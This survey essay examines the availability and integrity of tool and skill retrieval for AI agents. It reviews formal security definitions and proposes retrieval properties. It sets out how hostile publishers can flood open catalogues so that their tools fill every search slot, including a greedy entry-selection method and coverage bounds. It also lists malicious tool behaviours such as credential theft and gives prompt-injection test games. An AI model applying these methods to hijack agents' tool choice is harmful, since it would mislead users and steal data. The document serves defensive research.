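# Availability and Integrity of the Tools and Context That AI Agents Retrieve

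## How agents find tools and who controls what they see

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions. It reads a request, decides on a step, carries it out through software tools and reads the result. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a weather lookup, a database query or a payment. The model knows a tool only through text that gives its name, description and input format, or schema. An agent with a few tools can fit all of this text in its context, but an agent with thousands has to search for tools, and the search returns a short list. Anyone who can influence that list can influence what the agent does without touching the model, the user's request or the legitimate tools. The agent's security therefore depends partly on whether the tools a task needs reach the agent and whether someone has tampered with what does reach it.

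### Why the agent sees only a few tools

A language model can take only a limited number of tokens, or fragments of words, into account at once. This limit is its context window, and tool definitions take up space in it. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation of a search feature for its Claude models, says that a typical set-up with five services (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) uses about 55,000 tokens for definitions before Claude does any work. Loading only the three to five tools that a request needs typically cuts this by over 85%. According to Anthropic, Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from.

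Those are a vendor's figures for its own product, but outside evidence on skills points the same way. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded all 192 skills in a pool into an agent's context. The agent passed no more of the benchmark's checks than it had with no skills, and its token cost rose by 59%. They also cite earlier results on the same benchmark in which one relevant skill raised the pass rate by 17.8%, two or three raised it by 18.6%, and four or more by only 5.9%. So the short list improves the agent's results as well as saving money, and larger context windows will not obviously remove the need for it.

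### One request, from publication to result

Suppose a user asks an agent whether an email address comes from a service that hands out throwaway addresses. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026), a study of attacks on tool search, tests a request like this on ToolBench, a research catalogue of 11,759 tools, with five slots for the results. The process that determines which tools the agent sees starts well before the user types anything, and different people can write to each stage.

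A developer builds a tool that checks addresses against known throwaway services and publishes it in a registry, a public catalogue that takes entries from outsiders. The tool often runs on the developer's own machine and connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. In OpenAI's description of MCP, the agent's side requests a list of tools from the developer's server, calls one and receives the output. The developer writes the tool's metadata, which consists of its name, description and schema. The registry operator decides whether to admit the entry and can add labels or the results of scans to it.

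Skills reach a registry in much the same way, but they also contain instructions for the agent. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) explain in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* that the name and description in a skill's main file, SKILL.md, help determine when the skill is relevant, and that the agent reads the instructions in the rest of the file after loading the skill. The same publisher therefore writes both the text that helps an agent select the skill and some of the instructions the agent reads afterwards.

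Next, the operator of the retriever (the component that searches) builds an index of the entries. The operator may be the registry, the company behind the agent or the developer who deploys it. The two common kinds of index are keyword and embedding indexes. Keyword indexes typically use BM25, the standard formula, which scores an entry by the words it shares with the request, giving more weight to rare words and lowering the scores of long entries. Embedding indexes use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers (768 in SkillSeek), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Throwaway inbox" can then match "disposable email" even though they share no words.

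The operator also decides how much of the publisher's text goes into the index, and researchers disagree about how much to include. Yang and colleagues index the name, the description and four tags that a language model generates in advance. When they replaced the tags with the opening of the SKILL.md body, the agent's pass rate fell from 0.360 to 0.328. They also report a concurrent study by Zheng and colleagues in which hiding the body lowered accuracy in finding the right skill by 37 to 44 points. Both results may be correct, since the first measures whether the agent finishes the task and the second measures whether the right skill ranks first. The choice affects security because a longer indexed text gives the publisher more room to influence the ranking.

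When a request arrives in an embedding search, the retriever turns it into a list of numbers too and measures its distance from every entry, usually by cosine distance. If both lists are scaled to length one and treated as arrows *u* and *v*, the distance is 1 − *u*·*v*, which is zero when the arrows point the same way and one when they are at right angles. For a request *q* and a catalogue *T*, the retriever returns the candidate set *R*ₖ(*q*; *T*), which contains the *k* entries closest to *q*. Here, *k* is five.

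Even good matches are not very close to the request. Across Jawad and Brunel's email-validation requests, the nearest legitimate tool was at an average distance of 0.36, the lowest of their ten task types. For food management, the average was 0.54. An entry gets a slot by being closer to the request than its competitors, regardless of what the tool does when run. For the disposable-email request, the five nearest tools were disposable_email_detect, disposable_email_validation, disposable_email_detection, free_email_verification and mailcheck.

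Many systems add a reranking step, in which a slower model reads the request together with each of the best candidates and reorders them. SkillSeek fetches 20 skills by embedding and keeps five after reranking. A registry may also rank popular skills higher. Saha and colleagues modelled a skill's ranking score on ClawHub, the skill registry for the OpenClaw agent, as the sum of a keyword score, an embedding score and 0.08 × log(1 + downloads). They estimated that the average ClawHub skill has 579 downloads. If the logarithm is natural, the download term adds about 0.5 to that skill's score and nothing to a new skill's.

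So several parties influence the ranking. The retriever's operator sets the scoring formula and the number of results it returns. Publishers supply the text that is scored, and where downloads count towards the score, everyone who downloads also affects the ranking. The user supplies the request but often doesn't write the search query. In Anthropic's tool search, for example, Claude writes it.

The model reads the five entries and selects one or none. If it selects a tool, it also fills in the arguments, in this case the email address. The publisher can influence this selection too, because the model bases it on the same description that got the tool onto the list. OpenAI forbids plugin descriptions that disparage competitors or try to steer the model towards one plugin over another, which suggests that the company takes this kind of influence seriously.

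Finally, the agent's software sends the call to the tool host, the party whose machine runs the tool's code. The host sees the address, runs its code, and returns text that goes into the agent's context. The host may run code that no one has reviewed. Anthropic warns users of its connector directory that a developer controls which tools a connector exposes and can change them at any time. If the task takes several steps, the host's reply can also affect the next search query, because the model writes that query after reading the reply.

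The user does little in this process beyond writing one sentence at the start and perhaps approving the call before it runs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, places the indexing pipeline for an organisation's own documents inside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure undermines the security of the whole system. It places external content and tool outputs outside. An index over an open catalogue is hard to classify this way because the operator runs it as trusted infrastructure but strangers write its contents.

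### What current products search

How much of this applies to an agent depends on what its retriever searches. The table below is based on documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic sources are its page on tool search, the guide to its Connectors Directory (a catalogue of MCP servers), and *Scale to many tools with tool search*, which covers the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The OpenAI sources are *Tool search* and *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*.

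| Feature | What it searches | How it matches | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API tool search | Tools that the developer sends with the request, up to 10,000 of them held back for search | Text patterns (regular expressions) or BM25 keywords | Five tools by default |
| Claude Agent SDK | Tools registered with the agent, including those of connected MCP servers | Names and descriptions | Up to five tools by default |
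| Connector suggestions in Claude apps | The public directory; in Team and Enterprise chats, only connectors that the organisation has added | Relevance to the task, with a usage-based directory ranking | A suggestion to the user |
| OpenAI hosted tool search | Tools, tool groups and MCP servers that the developer declares in the request | Method unpublished | The matching tools |
| OpenAI client-executed search | Anything that the developer's application can look up | The developer's choice | Whatever the application returns |
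| App suggestions in ChatGPT | Available ChatGPT apps | Relevance to the conversation | A suggestion, then a prompt to connect on first use |

The built-in searches for developers cover only tools that a developer has connected, not a public catalogue. Someone who publishes a hostile tool in an open registry therefore cannot use it against an agent on the Claude API or on OpenAI's hosted search until a developer connects it. Anthropic's built-in search matches words and patterns in tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions. It does not use embeddings, so a developer who wants them has to write a custom search.

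Keyword search seems to sacrifice little quality. On a pool of 34,000 skills, Yang and colleagues measured a pass rate of 0.352 with no skills, 0.420 with plain BM25, and 0.409 and 0.442 with two versions of their embedding search plus reranking. They ran each condition once and do not claim that the differences are real. Publishers still write the text that keyword search matches, however, so a hostile one can use the same methods as any other developer to make its tool appear for more requests. Anthropic advises developers to write descriptions with the keywords that users would use, and notes that a name like search_slack_messages surfaces for a wider range of requests than query_slack.

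OpenAI's hosted search differs in that the model still sees the name and description of everything searchable at the start of a request, at least at the level of the group or server. The individual tools inside a group or server stay hidden until a search loads them. According to the guide, the model relies on a group's description to decide when to load its tools, so a rival entry can make a group look less relevant but can't hide it.

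On both platforms, the only remaining way for an outsider to add tools is through an MCP server that the developer has connected. The developer approves the server, but its operator writes the list of tools and can add to it. The limits that Anthropic lists for tool search cover the number of tools, the number of results and the length of the query, but not how many of the five results can come from one server. If a developer connects a server run by a careless or dishonest operator, the catalogue becomes partly open, even if the other servers are good.

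The consumer apps do find tools in public directories. Claude can suggest a connector the user has never connected, and its setting for searching the directory for suggestions is on by default. Every entry in the directory is eligible, and Anthropic says it accepts no payment for placement. ChatGPT's suggestions work similarly. OpenAI was still experimenting with signals such as conversational context, usage patterns and user preferences when it opened its directory to outside developers, according to *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. The user has to agree before a new app or connector does anything. This is a real safeguard against hostile tools but a weaker one against hidden tools, because the user sees the suggestion but not the alternatives that weren't suggested.

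The agents most exposed are those that search an open catalogue and load what they find without asking. Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers build such agents. Anthropic's documentation points to an example of tool search with embeddings, though the developer must still send every tool that the search can return. OpenAI's client-executed search can return tools that were absent from the original request, and OpenAI advises developers to treat this as an advanced workflow and to expose only trusted definitions. Skill registries are the other obvious case, since agents as well as people can search them and install skills. Experiments on embedding search over open catalogues therefore apply directly to these agents, but only indirectly to someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT with a few approved connectors.

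### Who may publish, and how large the catalogues are

Jawad and Brunel describe the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store as open, self-service catalogues. They report that publishers need only prove they own a namespace or builder profile, for which a free GitHub account or a low-cost domain is enough. They find no identity checks, no quota on entries and no review of content before publication by default. Operators deal with abuse after publication, typically once an agent has already used the entry. Jawad and Brunel have some reason to stress this openness because their attack depends on it. Anthropic's guide confirms part of their account: the open MCP Registry requires proof of domain ownership, while Anthropic's own directory does not. This proof ties an entry to a domain but reveals little about who owns the domain or how many others that person has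 bought.

Skill registries are already large. Saha and colleagues give these figures for May 2026:

| Registry | Skills |
|---|---|
| LobeHub | 288,000 |
| Skills.sh | 91,000 |
| ClawHub | 64,000 |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,000 |

Adding these counts together could count some skills twice, because more than one registry can list the same skill. Yang and colleagues cite a crawl that found 238,180 skills across the major platforms combined, fewer than the table gives for LobeHub alone, so the counts depend on date and method. There are too many skills for anyone to read them all, so operators rely on automatic checks. The ClawHub-style process that Saha and colleagues rebuilt for their experiments scans skills and can block those it judges malicious. Malicious skills have still got into public registries.

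Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a server to Anthropic's directory, except that on Team and Enterprise plans an owner has to do it. After an automatic scan checks the server against Anthropic's policies, the server appears by default with a "Community" label. Anthropic may later give a "Verified" label to servers it finds especially useful, and its reviewers test each tool as part of that process. Anthropic says the Verified label is neither a security audit nor a guarantee. OpenAI reviews ChatGPT apps before it publishes them.

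Stricter admission makes an attack harder but doesn't change how tools are ranked. Jawad and Brunel point out that identity checks restrict who may publish but don't affect where an entry falls in the embedding space. A verified publisher can place a tool close to a popular request in that space, just as an anonymous one can.

### A sound list and a corrupted one

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that authorized people can use it when they need it. In the email example, a host that copies the address to a data broker breaks confidentiality, and a publisher who manipulates the ranking breaks integrity.

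A tool can be unavailable to an agent even when it works perfectly and every server is up. If the retriever never puts the disposable-email checker in one of the five slots, the agent can't use it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate availability for agents with crashes, endless loops and runaway consumption of resources, which is how the word is normally used. An operator who watches only for crashes would not notice that the checker is missing from the results.

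The email request can therefore go wrong in two different ways. In the first, the retriever returns the five legitimate tools listed earlier, and the model picks free_email_verification, whose name suggests that it checks for free mail providers rather than disposable ones. The right tool was also in the list, so a better model or a clearer description might prevent this mistake.

In the second case, the list itself is wrong. When Jawad and Brunel added their hostile entries to the catalogue, the same request returned a hostile disposable_email_finder in third place, and mailcheck dropped out. A careful model could still have chosen well, since disposable_email_detect remained at the top, but not if hostile tools had filled all five slots. The model can only select one of the returned tools or none, and if it selects none, the user still doesn't know whether the address is disposable.

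## Formal definitions of what should be protected

Most formal definitions of agent security assume that the agent already has its list of tools. They specify which calls the agent may make, where it may send data and what a tool may do when it runs. None of them requires the list to include the right tool, so an agent can satisfy them all even if every tool on the list is useless.

### Authorized calls

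Whether a call is safe depends on who asked for it and why. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a check of 45 hostile tasks from AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks of attacks on agents. For every task, one author found an ordinary situation in which a real user would ask for the same action. For example, forwarding a security code to an outsider might be theft, or it might be a user sharing a login with a partner, and a filter that reads only the command can't tell which.

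*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as secure if four conditions all hold. The agent is still pursuing the user's goal (task alignment), and the action serves that goal (action alignment). The instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source (source authorization), and the data it sends is allowed to go to its destination (data isolation). The attacker can write malicious prompts, web pages, emails, API responses and entries in the agent's memory. The framework takes login systems and access controls as given, although it notes that they may not be enough. It lists violations of confidentiality and integrity as the attacker's goals, but not loss of availability.

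The source condition has an exception that matters for tool search. Text from a stranger, such as a recipe on a website, may guide the agent as long as the resulting action serves the user's goal. But the formula already requires every action to serve the goal, so the exception always applies and the source condition never rules anything out. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe page tells the agent which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the purchase serves the goal of ordering ingredients, but their formula would allow it. A hostile tool description is much like the recipe page, since a stranger wrote it and choosing the tool appears to serve the goal.

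*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines four properties, two of which address similar concerns. Instruction Integrity requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, which can include an instruction to follow some outside content. Data Flow Integrity requires the system to mark sensitive data when the agent reads it and to block calls that would send it to an unauthorized destination. An agent can satisfy the first and fail the second. Suppose a user asks it to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and hostile text in a log file gets the agent to include passwords from a settings file. The email satisfies Instruction Integrity because the user asked for it, but it violates Data Flow Integrity because the user never authorized sending the passwords to the teammate.

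Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define a boundary of this kind as noninterference, an older idea from computer security. Roughly, an input without authority should not be able to change a protected output. Let Bad(*y*) = 1 if the agent's response *y* breaks the policy. Give the agent either a hostile text *O* or a harmless text *O*₀ that contains the same permitted information. The agent is secure up to a margin ε if, for any *O* that an efficient attacker can produce,

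|Pr[Bad(*y*) = 1 given *O*] − Pr[Bad(*y*) = 1 given *O*₀]| ≤ ε.

The attacker writes retrieved content and tool outputs. The system prompt, the user's request, the policy, the model and the scoring code are all out of reach. Alpay and Alpay test the definition with three games:

- In the instruction-integrity game, a document contains an instruction to print a marker.
- In the retrieval-confidentiality game, a record belonging to another customer contains a secret.
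- In the capability-integrity game, a tool's output asks for a forbidden action.

The attacker wins if the marker, the secret or the forbidden action appears in the response.

The games used two very small models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with 16 attacked runs per game for each defence. Without a defence, the models proposed the forbidden action in 15 of 16 runs. When a filter deleted that action from the text before the models read it, they never proposed it. Putting boundary markers around the untrusted text and labelling it as data increased leaks of the secret from 3 runs in 16 with no defence to 9 in 16. These numbers are too small to draw many conclusions from about current models, but they illustrate the difference between removing hostile text and asking a model to ignore it.

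The benchmark can't detect a loss of availability. It scores how well the agent does its task only in the harmless runs, so an attack that made the agent fail without revealing or doing anything forbidden would not be counted. The definition could in principle cover this case if Bad(*y*) = 1 whenever the agent ends up without a working tool, but it would still not apply to a comparison between five hostile tools and five good ones. It compares only texts with the same permitted information, and the agent is permitted to read the tools' descriptions, which differ between the two sets.

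### What a tool does when it runs

An authorized call can still run hostile code, so Qu and colleagues add Tool Integrity, which requires the system to confine every skill, plugin or script to its declared interface and documented behaviour. For example, a skill that generates images must not also read the user's login keys and send them to a remote server.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 ways a hostile tool might behave, sorted by the three traditional security properties. It doesn't claim that the list is complete.

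| Property | Hostile behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the user's prompt and the agent's activity to a remote server; saving them locally for later theft; sending local files to a remote server; searching for credentials; using stolen credentials |
| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting local files; deleting database records; downloading hostile code |
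| Availability | Taking over the main processor; taking over the graphics processor; delaying the response; encrypting the agent's files |

The attacker here is a developer who writes the tool's name, description and code but can't see the user's agent or tasks. The harm begins after the user installs the tool and the agent selects it. Hu and colleagues assume both steps have happened because earlier studies had concentrated on them. The attacker doesn't have to compromise anything else in the system. The tool has access to files and credentials because the agent runs it as a legitimate tool.

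The boundaries between the three properties are partly a matter of convention. Deleting the agent's files counts as an integrity violation and encrypting them as an availability violation, although the agent can't read them in either case. More importantly for tool search, all four availability behaviours require the hostile tool to run, so they don't cover a tool that merely takes a better tool's place in the results without using processor time or causing delay.

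### Judgement and the claim to completeness

The remaining property of Qu and colleagues, Judgment Integrity, concerns cases in which hostile text sways the agent without giving it any instruction. Their example is a paper that describes itself as widely regarded by leading experts as the best in its field, and so gets a better review from an agent. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let δ be an addition to *d* that would not change the correct answer. Judgment Integrity requires that

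*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ δ is the data with the addition.

Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that earlier work had already defined agent security by saying that it assumed trusted tools and left out manipulated reasoning. They are right about a tool's code, though the framework of Siu and colleagues does allow for hostile API responses. They also respond to the objection that Judgment Integrity is too vague to be useful. They concede that it is harder to define than their other properties, but argue that this is a reason to state it explicitly. Judgment Integrity does depend on a task having a correct answer, which a paper review may not have. It is easier to apply to tool choice, because a benchmark can pair each request with the right tool, as Jawad and Brunel did for 1,500 requests.

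The last objection is that no practical system could meet the standard. They judge that no existing defence covers all four properties, but reply that the standard is an ideal for comparing systems, just as software engineers find it useful to define a correct program even when they can't prove that a large one is correct. That seems right, but it makes it more important for the ideal to be complete.

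Qu and colleagues argue that four integrity properties, when all of them hold, protect every stage of an agent's work. They compare an agent to a compiler, which has to turn a program into machine instructions that do what the program prescribes. At each step, the agent reasons about data, constructs a call or executes one. Judgment Integrity protects the reasoning, Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity protect the construction of the call, and Tool Integrity protects its execution. However, their stages don't include retrieval, which determines the tools an agent can consider before it starts to reason about which one to use.

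### A safe call from a hostile list

Suppose an attacker's tools fill all five slots for the disposable-email request. Jawad and Brunel found that this happened in 30% of their test requests about email validation when the catalogue contained 30 hostile entries. The agent calls one of the five tools with the address the user supplied. The tool promptly returns "not disposable", as it does for every address.

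The user asked for the check, so the call is authorized and serves the goal. The only argument is the address, which the user meant to send to a checker. The descriptions contain no hidden instructions, and the agent picked the best match of the five. The tool reads no files, contacts no other server and hardly uses the processor, so it does nothing on Hu and colleagues' list. AgentSecBench would find no marker, secret or forbidden action in the response, but the answer is worthless and the user has no reason to doubt it.

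As written, the definition of Tool Integrity mainly covers undeclared extra behavior and barely addresses poor work. On a stricter reading, this tool could violate it, because the tool documents a check that it doesn't perform. That reading wouldn't help much, because the attacker can use tools that do exactly what they document. Five tools with the accurate description "check the format of any email address, including disposable ones" could fill the list just as well if it matched the request closely enough.

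The definitions miss this attack because they restrict the calls an agent makes, and an agent that never made a call would satisfy every restriction. Computer scientists call such restrictions safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. Availability at retrieval is closer to a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, and restricting calls cannot guarantee that.

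It seems clearer to state the requirements for retrieval separately than to extend Judgment Integrity to cover them, although extending it would be the easiest repair. Qu and colleagues define *d* as the data that the agent must read, which here means the five entries. If *d* were instead the whole catalogue, and *J* covered the search as well as the agent's choice, adding useless hostile entries would count as an irrelevant change and the decision would have to stay the same. This would rule out the attack, but the retriever's operator would then have to guarantee what had been a property of the agent's reasoning. The extended definition also wouldn't address who published the tools or whether anyone notices when a search goes wrong.

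### Properties for retrieval

A list of such requirements could look like this:

1. **Presence.** If the candidate set would contain a legitimate tool for the task without the attacker's interference, it still contains one with it.
2. **Earned rank.** An entry's position reflects what the tool does, and nobody can improve it through false descriptions, duplicate entries or fake downloads.
3. **Reviewed metadata.** The name, description and schema that the retriever indexes and the agent reads are the ones that a reviewer approved.
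4. **Authentic publisher.** The entry really comes from the party that it names.
5. **Visible failure.** The agent or the user can tell when a search has failed to return a suitable tool.

The first two properties are based on Jawad and Brunel, who describe their attack as a compromise of availability and integrity at the retrieval layer. The other three properties, and the exact wording of the first two, combine points that researchers and vendors make separately.

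Jawad and Brunel call the loss of presence "denial of visibility." Their main measure of it at the retrieval stage is the domination rate, which counts only requests where hostile tools fill every slot. Presence can be lost before that point, for instance when the list contains three hostile tools and two legitimate ones that do something else. The condition about the attacker's interference distinguishes an attack from poor retrieval. If the retriever would have missed the right tool anyway, the operator has a quality problem that more security won't fix.

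Earned rank is the hardest of the five to define. It applies the idea behind Judgment Integrity to the retriever, but a strict version would forbid too much, because a clearer description should help a tool rank higher. A false description is plainly manipulation, and so are fifty entries for one function. A truthful description that contains every possible synonym falls somewhere between clarity and manipulation, and there is no obvious test for separating the two.

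The argument for reviewed metadata is that, as Anthropic warns, a connector's developer can change its tools at any time. A registry could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved text and check the current text against it at each load. But this would protect only the text. When a tool runs on its developer's machine, the code can change while the description stays the same, so Tool Integrity is still necessary.

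Authentic publisher adapts Siu and colleagues' source authorization from people who give commands to people who publish tools. It does not prevent one person from owning many authentic accounts, or an attacker from taking over a real publisher. Jawad and Brunel cite a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a project that distributes its software through the npm package registry. The attackers hijacked TanStack's release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. These versions had valid provenance because they went out through the project's own trusted channel.

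The position paper by Siu and colleagues is a partial precedent for visible failure. They want systems to keep an inspectable record of authorization decisions, and they note that a system can flag a problem without blocking the action. A search could likewise record what it returned and what had changed since the last similar request. Checking for a weak match between the request and the results, the most obvious warning sign, would not detect this attack, because hostile entries are retrieved by matching the request better than legitimate ones do.

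### Can the agent just stop?

Lost availability may be more than a nuisance, even if an agent can say that it found no suitable tool and nobody loses money or data.

Agents under attack rarely stop. In Jawad and Brunel's tests with 100 hostile entries in the catalogue, GPT-4o declined to pick a tool in 7.0% of requests, up from 2.0% before the attack, and GPT-4o-mini declined in 3.8%, up from 0.2%. GPT-4o selected a hostile tool in 84.8% of requests and a legitimate one in only about 8%. These are older models and a newer one might be more careful, but an agent that sees five well-described tools for its task has no obvious reason to stop.

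In practice, the attack usually replaces the legitimate tool with a hostile one. Once the agent calls that tool, any of the 13 behaviours that Hu and colleagues describe can follow, including credential theft. Jawad and Brunel tested non-functional tools and recorded only whether the agent selected them, so their figures measure how often substitution happens, not the damage it causes. They also count an abstention as a failed attack, which they note understates the harm because the user's task still fails.

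A false answer can be worse than no answer. If the email checker always returns "not disposable", a company that uses it to screen new accounts will let in the ones it wanted to keep out, and its logs will record a successful check for each. A missing tool can cause similar harm, even if the agent never calls a hostile one, when the missing tool is a safeguard. For example, an agent that treats a fraud check as optional may approve a payment when it can't find a checker.

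Training agents to stop more readily has two problems. Siu and colleagues observe that an agent that refuses every action that looks harmful loses its usefulness without making anything safer. And if an attacker wants to keep a competitor's tool out of use, an agent that stops does exactly that.

Still, stopping is enough in many cases. If the only payment tools on the list are hostile, making no payment is far better than using one of them. A user who is present and in no hurry can look for a tool elsewhere, provided the agent admits that it didn't find one. Sometimes the agent doesn't need a tool at all. Jawad and Brunel's hostile tools took all five slots for one request that asked for a language learning and review schedule, which a language model can write by itself. A single missed email check is also a much smaller loss than a stolen password. Lost availability is a nuisance when the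 agent notices it, tells the user and can safely do nothing, but otherwise it can itself be a security failure.

### Which attackers can break which properties

The definitions above make different assumptions about who can be trusted, but none treats a dishonest catalogue as the main threat. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey comes closer. Its five classes of adversary include a supply-chain attacker who publishes a compromised plugin, an insider, and a compromised outside service, such as a vector database (a store of embeddings) that starts to return poisoned results. But the classes don't distinguish a publisher with one entry from one with a hundred accounts, a difference that is crucial for ranking.

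The table below is also a synthesis. An ordinary publisher has one account in their own name, while a Sybil publisher controls several accounts that look independent. The difference matters only if the catalogue limits how many results can come from one publisher, because otherwise one account can fill the list. A hijacked trusted publisher may be able to do harm with a single update, because the user may need that publisher's own tool. The tool host normally has no part in the first search, but its reply can influence later ones. The registry operator is the hardest to defend against because it controls both the list and most of the evidence that something is wrong with it. The table assumes that the operator also runs the search.

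| Attacker | Presence | Earned rank | Reviewed metadata | Authentic publisher | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary publisher | One entry displaces at most one tool; many entries can displace all of them if there is no limit per publisher | Can break it with false descriptions | Can break it if updates skip review | Can't break it, though a look-alike name may mislead | Can break it with plausible false answers |
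| Sybil publisher | Can break it despite a limit per publisher | Can also use fake downloads and ratings | Can break it if updates skip review | Each account may be genuine, but they aren't independent | Can break it, and a second hostile tool can confirm the false answer |
| Hijacked trusted publisher | Can withdraw or replace the needed tool | Inherits the real publisher's reputation | Can break it if updates skip review | Breaks it, even though identity checks may still pass | Can break it under a trusted name |
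| Tool host | Can steer later searches through its replies | Can break it only if the index takes metadata from the host | Can break it by serving new definitions after review | Can't break it | Can break it with plausible false answers |
| Registry operator | Can remove any entry from the results | Sets the ranking | Can alter the text or the record of the review | Can break it unless publishers sign their entries with their own keys | Can hide the change from everyone else |

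## When hostile entries can fill every slot

A publisher with enough entries can push every legitimate tool out of the candidate set. Jawad and Brunel call this top-*k* domination, and most of the theory about it comes from their paper. Part of the theory is simple geometry and holds exactly. The rest depends on how well a language model can write tool descriptions to specification, which only experiments can determine.

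### The exact condition

Let *a*ₖ(*q*) be the distance from the request *q* to the *k*-th nearest hostile entry, and let *b*₁(*q*) be the distance to the nearest legitimate one. If *a*ₖ is smaller, at least *k* hostile entries rank above every legitimate tool, and they fill all *k* slots. If *b*₁ is smaller, at most *k* − 1 hostile entries rank above the nearest legitimate tool, so it gets a slot. Leaving ties aside, domination occurs exactly when

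*a*ₖ(*q*) < *b*₁(*q*).

Suppose the five hostile entries nearest to a request lie at (invented) distances of 0.24, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.34, and the nearest legitimate tool lies at 0.36. The hostile entries fill all five available slots because each is closer to the request than the legitimate tool. If the legitimate tool were at 0.33, it would take the fifth slot.

Adding more legitimate tools for the task, even a thousand, makes a catalogue safer only if one of them is closer to the request than the legitimate tools already there.

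Hiding one particular tool can take fewer entries than filling every slot. A tool that ranks *j*-th among the legitimate ones drops off the list once *k* − *j* + 1 hostile entries are closer to the request than it is. In the disposable-email example, mailcheck ranked fifth, so one hostile entry removed it. Removing disposable_email_detect, which ranked first, would have taken five.

### Covering a request

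The attacker in this model can't see the legitimate entries or run the deployed retriever, so it can't calculate *b*₁. Jawad and Brunel replace *b*₁ with a fixed distance δ. A hostile entry covers a request if it lies within δ of the request, measured with the attacker's own embedding model. If five hostile entries cover a request and the nearest legitimate tool is farther than δ from it, the hostile entries dominate.

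Covering is only a proxy for domination. In the example above, only three of the five hostile entries cover the request at δ = 0.30, but hostile entries still fill the list. At δ = 0.35 all five cover it, but a legitimate tool at distance 0.33 would keep its slot.

Someone who knew the legitimate catalogue could choose δ so that the nearest legitimate tool lies beyond it for a share 1 − β of requests. Jawad and Brunel show that, in this case,

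Pr[domination] ≥ Pr[*a*ₖ ≤ δ] × (1 − β),

provided that *a*ₖ and *b*₁ are independent. They consider this reasonable because the attacker writes the hostile entries without seeing the legitimate ones. That seems doubtful, since an oddly worded request may be far from both kinds. Fortunately for the argument, the assumption hardly matters. Without it, the right-hand side becomes Pr[*a*ₖ ≤ δ] − β. If five hostile entries cover 90% of requests and β is 10%, the guaranteed domination rate falls only from 81% to 80%.

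### Choosing which entries to publish

The attacker can publish at most *B* entries and wants each target request to have *r* covers, where *r* is normally equal to *k*. If *N*(*q*; *M*) is the number of entries in the set *M* that cover *q*, the attacker looks for the set of at most *B* entries that maximises

Σ min{*r*, *N*(*q*; *M*)},

summed over the target requests. With *r* = 5, a sixth cover for the same request earns nothing, so the attacker does better to spend the entry elsewhere.

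Barman, Fawzi and colleagues studied the general form of this objective in *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019). Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Jawad and Brunel instead use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most requests still short of their quota.

The greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score, because adding an entry never lowers the score and an entry's contribution can only shrink as the set grows. At any step, adding all *B* entries of the best set would close the remaining gap to the best score. At least one of those entries would close at least 1/*B* of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *B* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)ᴮ of the best score, which is less than 1/*e*.

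Barman and colleagues show that the greedy guarantee doesn't improve as the quota rises. Their method solves a relaxed version of the problem and rounds the answer. For a quota of *r*, it guarantees 1 − *r*ʳ*e*⁻ʳ/*r*! of the optimum, or about 82% when the quota is five. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (Fahrbach, Liaee and Zadimoghaddam, 2026) gives a faster version, along with cases in which the greedy method reaches only 63%. An attacker could therefore sometimes do better than Jawad and Brunel's method.

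However, none of these guarantees applies to the domination rate. Four covers for each of 100 requests would score 400 out of a possible 500, or 80%, but no request would reach its quota of five. If the attacker counted only fully covered requests, only the fifth cover for each request would raise the score. Contributions would then no longer shrink as the set grew, and the proof would fail.

An earlier attack on text search needed only one hostile passage in the results, which is a quota of one. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, prove that finding the best use of several passages is NP-hard in that case too. They usually got better results from a given number of passages by grouping similar queries and writing one passage for each group, although a greedy method did slightly better in some cases with few passages.

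### When the pool of candidates is large enough

The greedy method needs candidates to choose from. In Jawad and Brunel's attack, a language model repeatedly reads a random sample of the target requests and writes a batch of entries meant to suit all of them. Their convergence theorem concerns the resulting pool and makes two assumptions:

- If a request is in the sample, each entry written for that sample covers it with a probability of at least *p*, which is greater than zero.
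- Once the sample is fixed, whether one entry covers the request is independent of whether another does.

The theorem states that, as the pool grows, the probability that every target request has at least *r* covers approaches one. The proof treats the candidates as a long series of coin tosses. If a request has a chance *s* of being in each sample, each of *M* candidates covers it with probability at least *sp*, so the expected number of covers is at least μ = *Msp*. A Chernoff bound, which limits how often such a count falls far below its average, then gives

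Pr[fewer than *r* covers] ≤ exp(−(μ − *r*)² / 2μ),

as long as μ is at least *r*.

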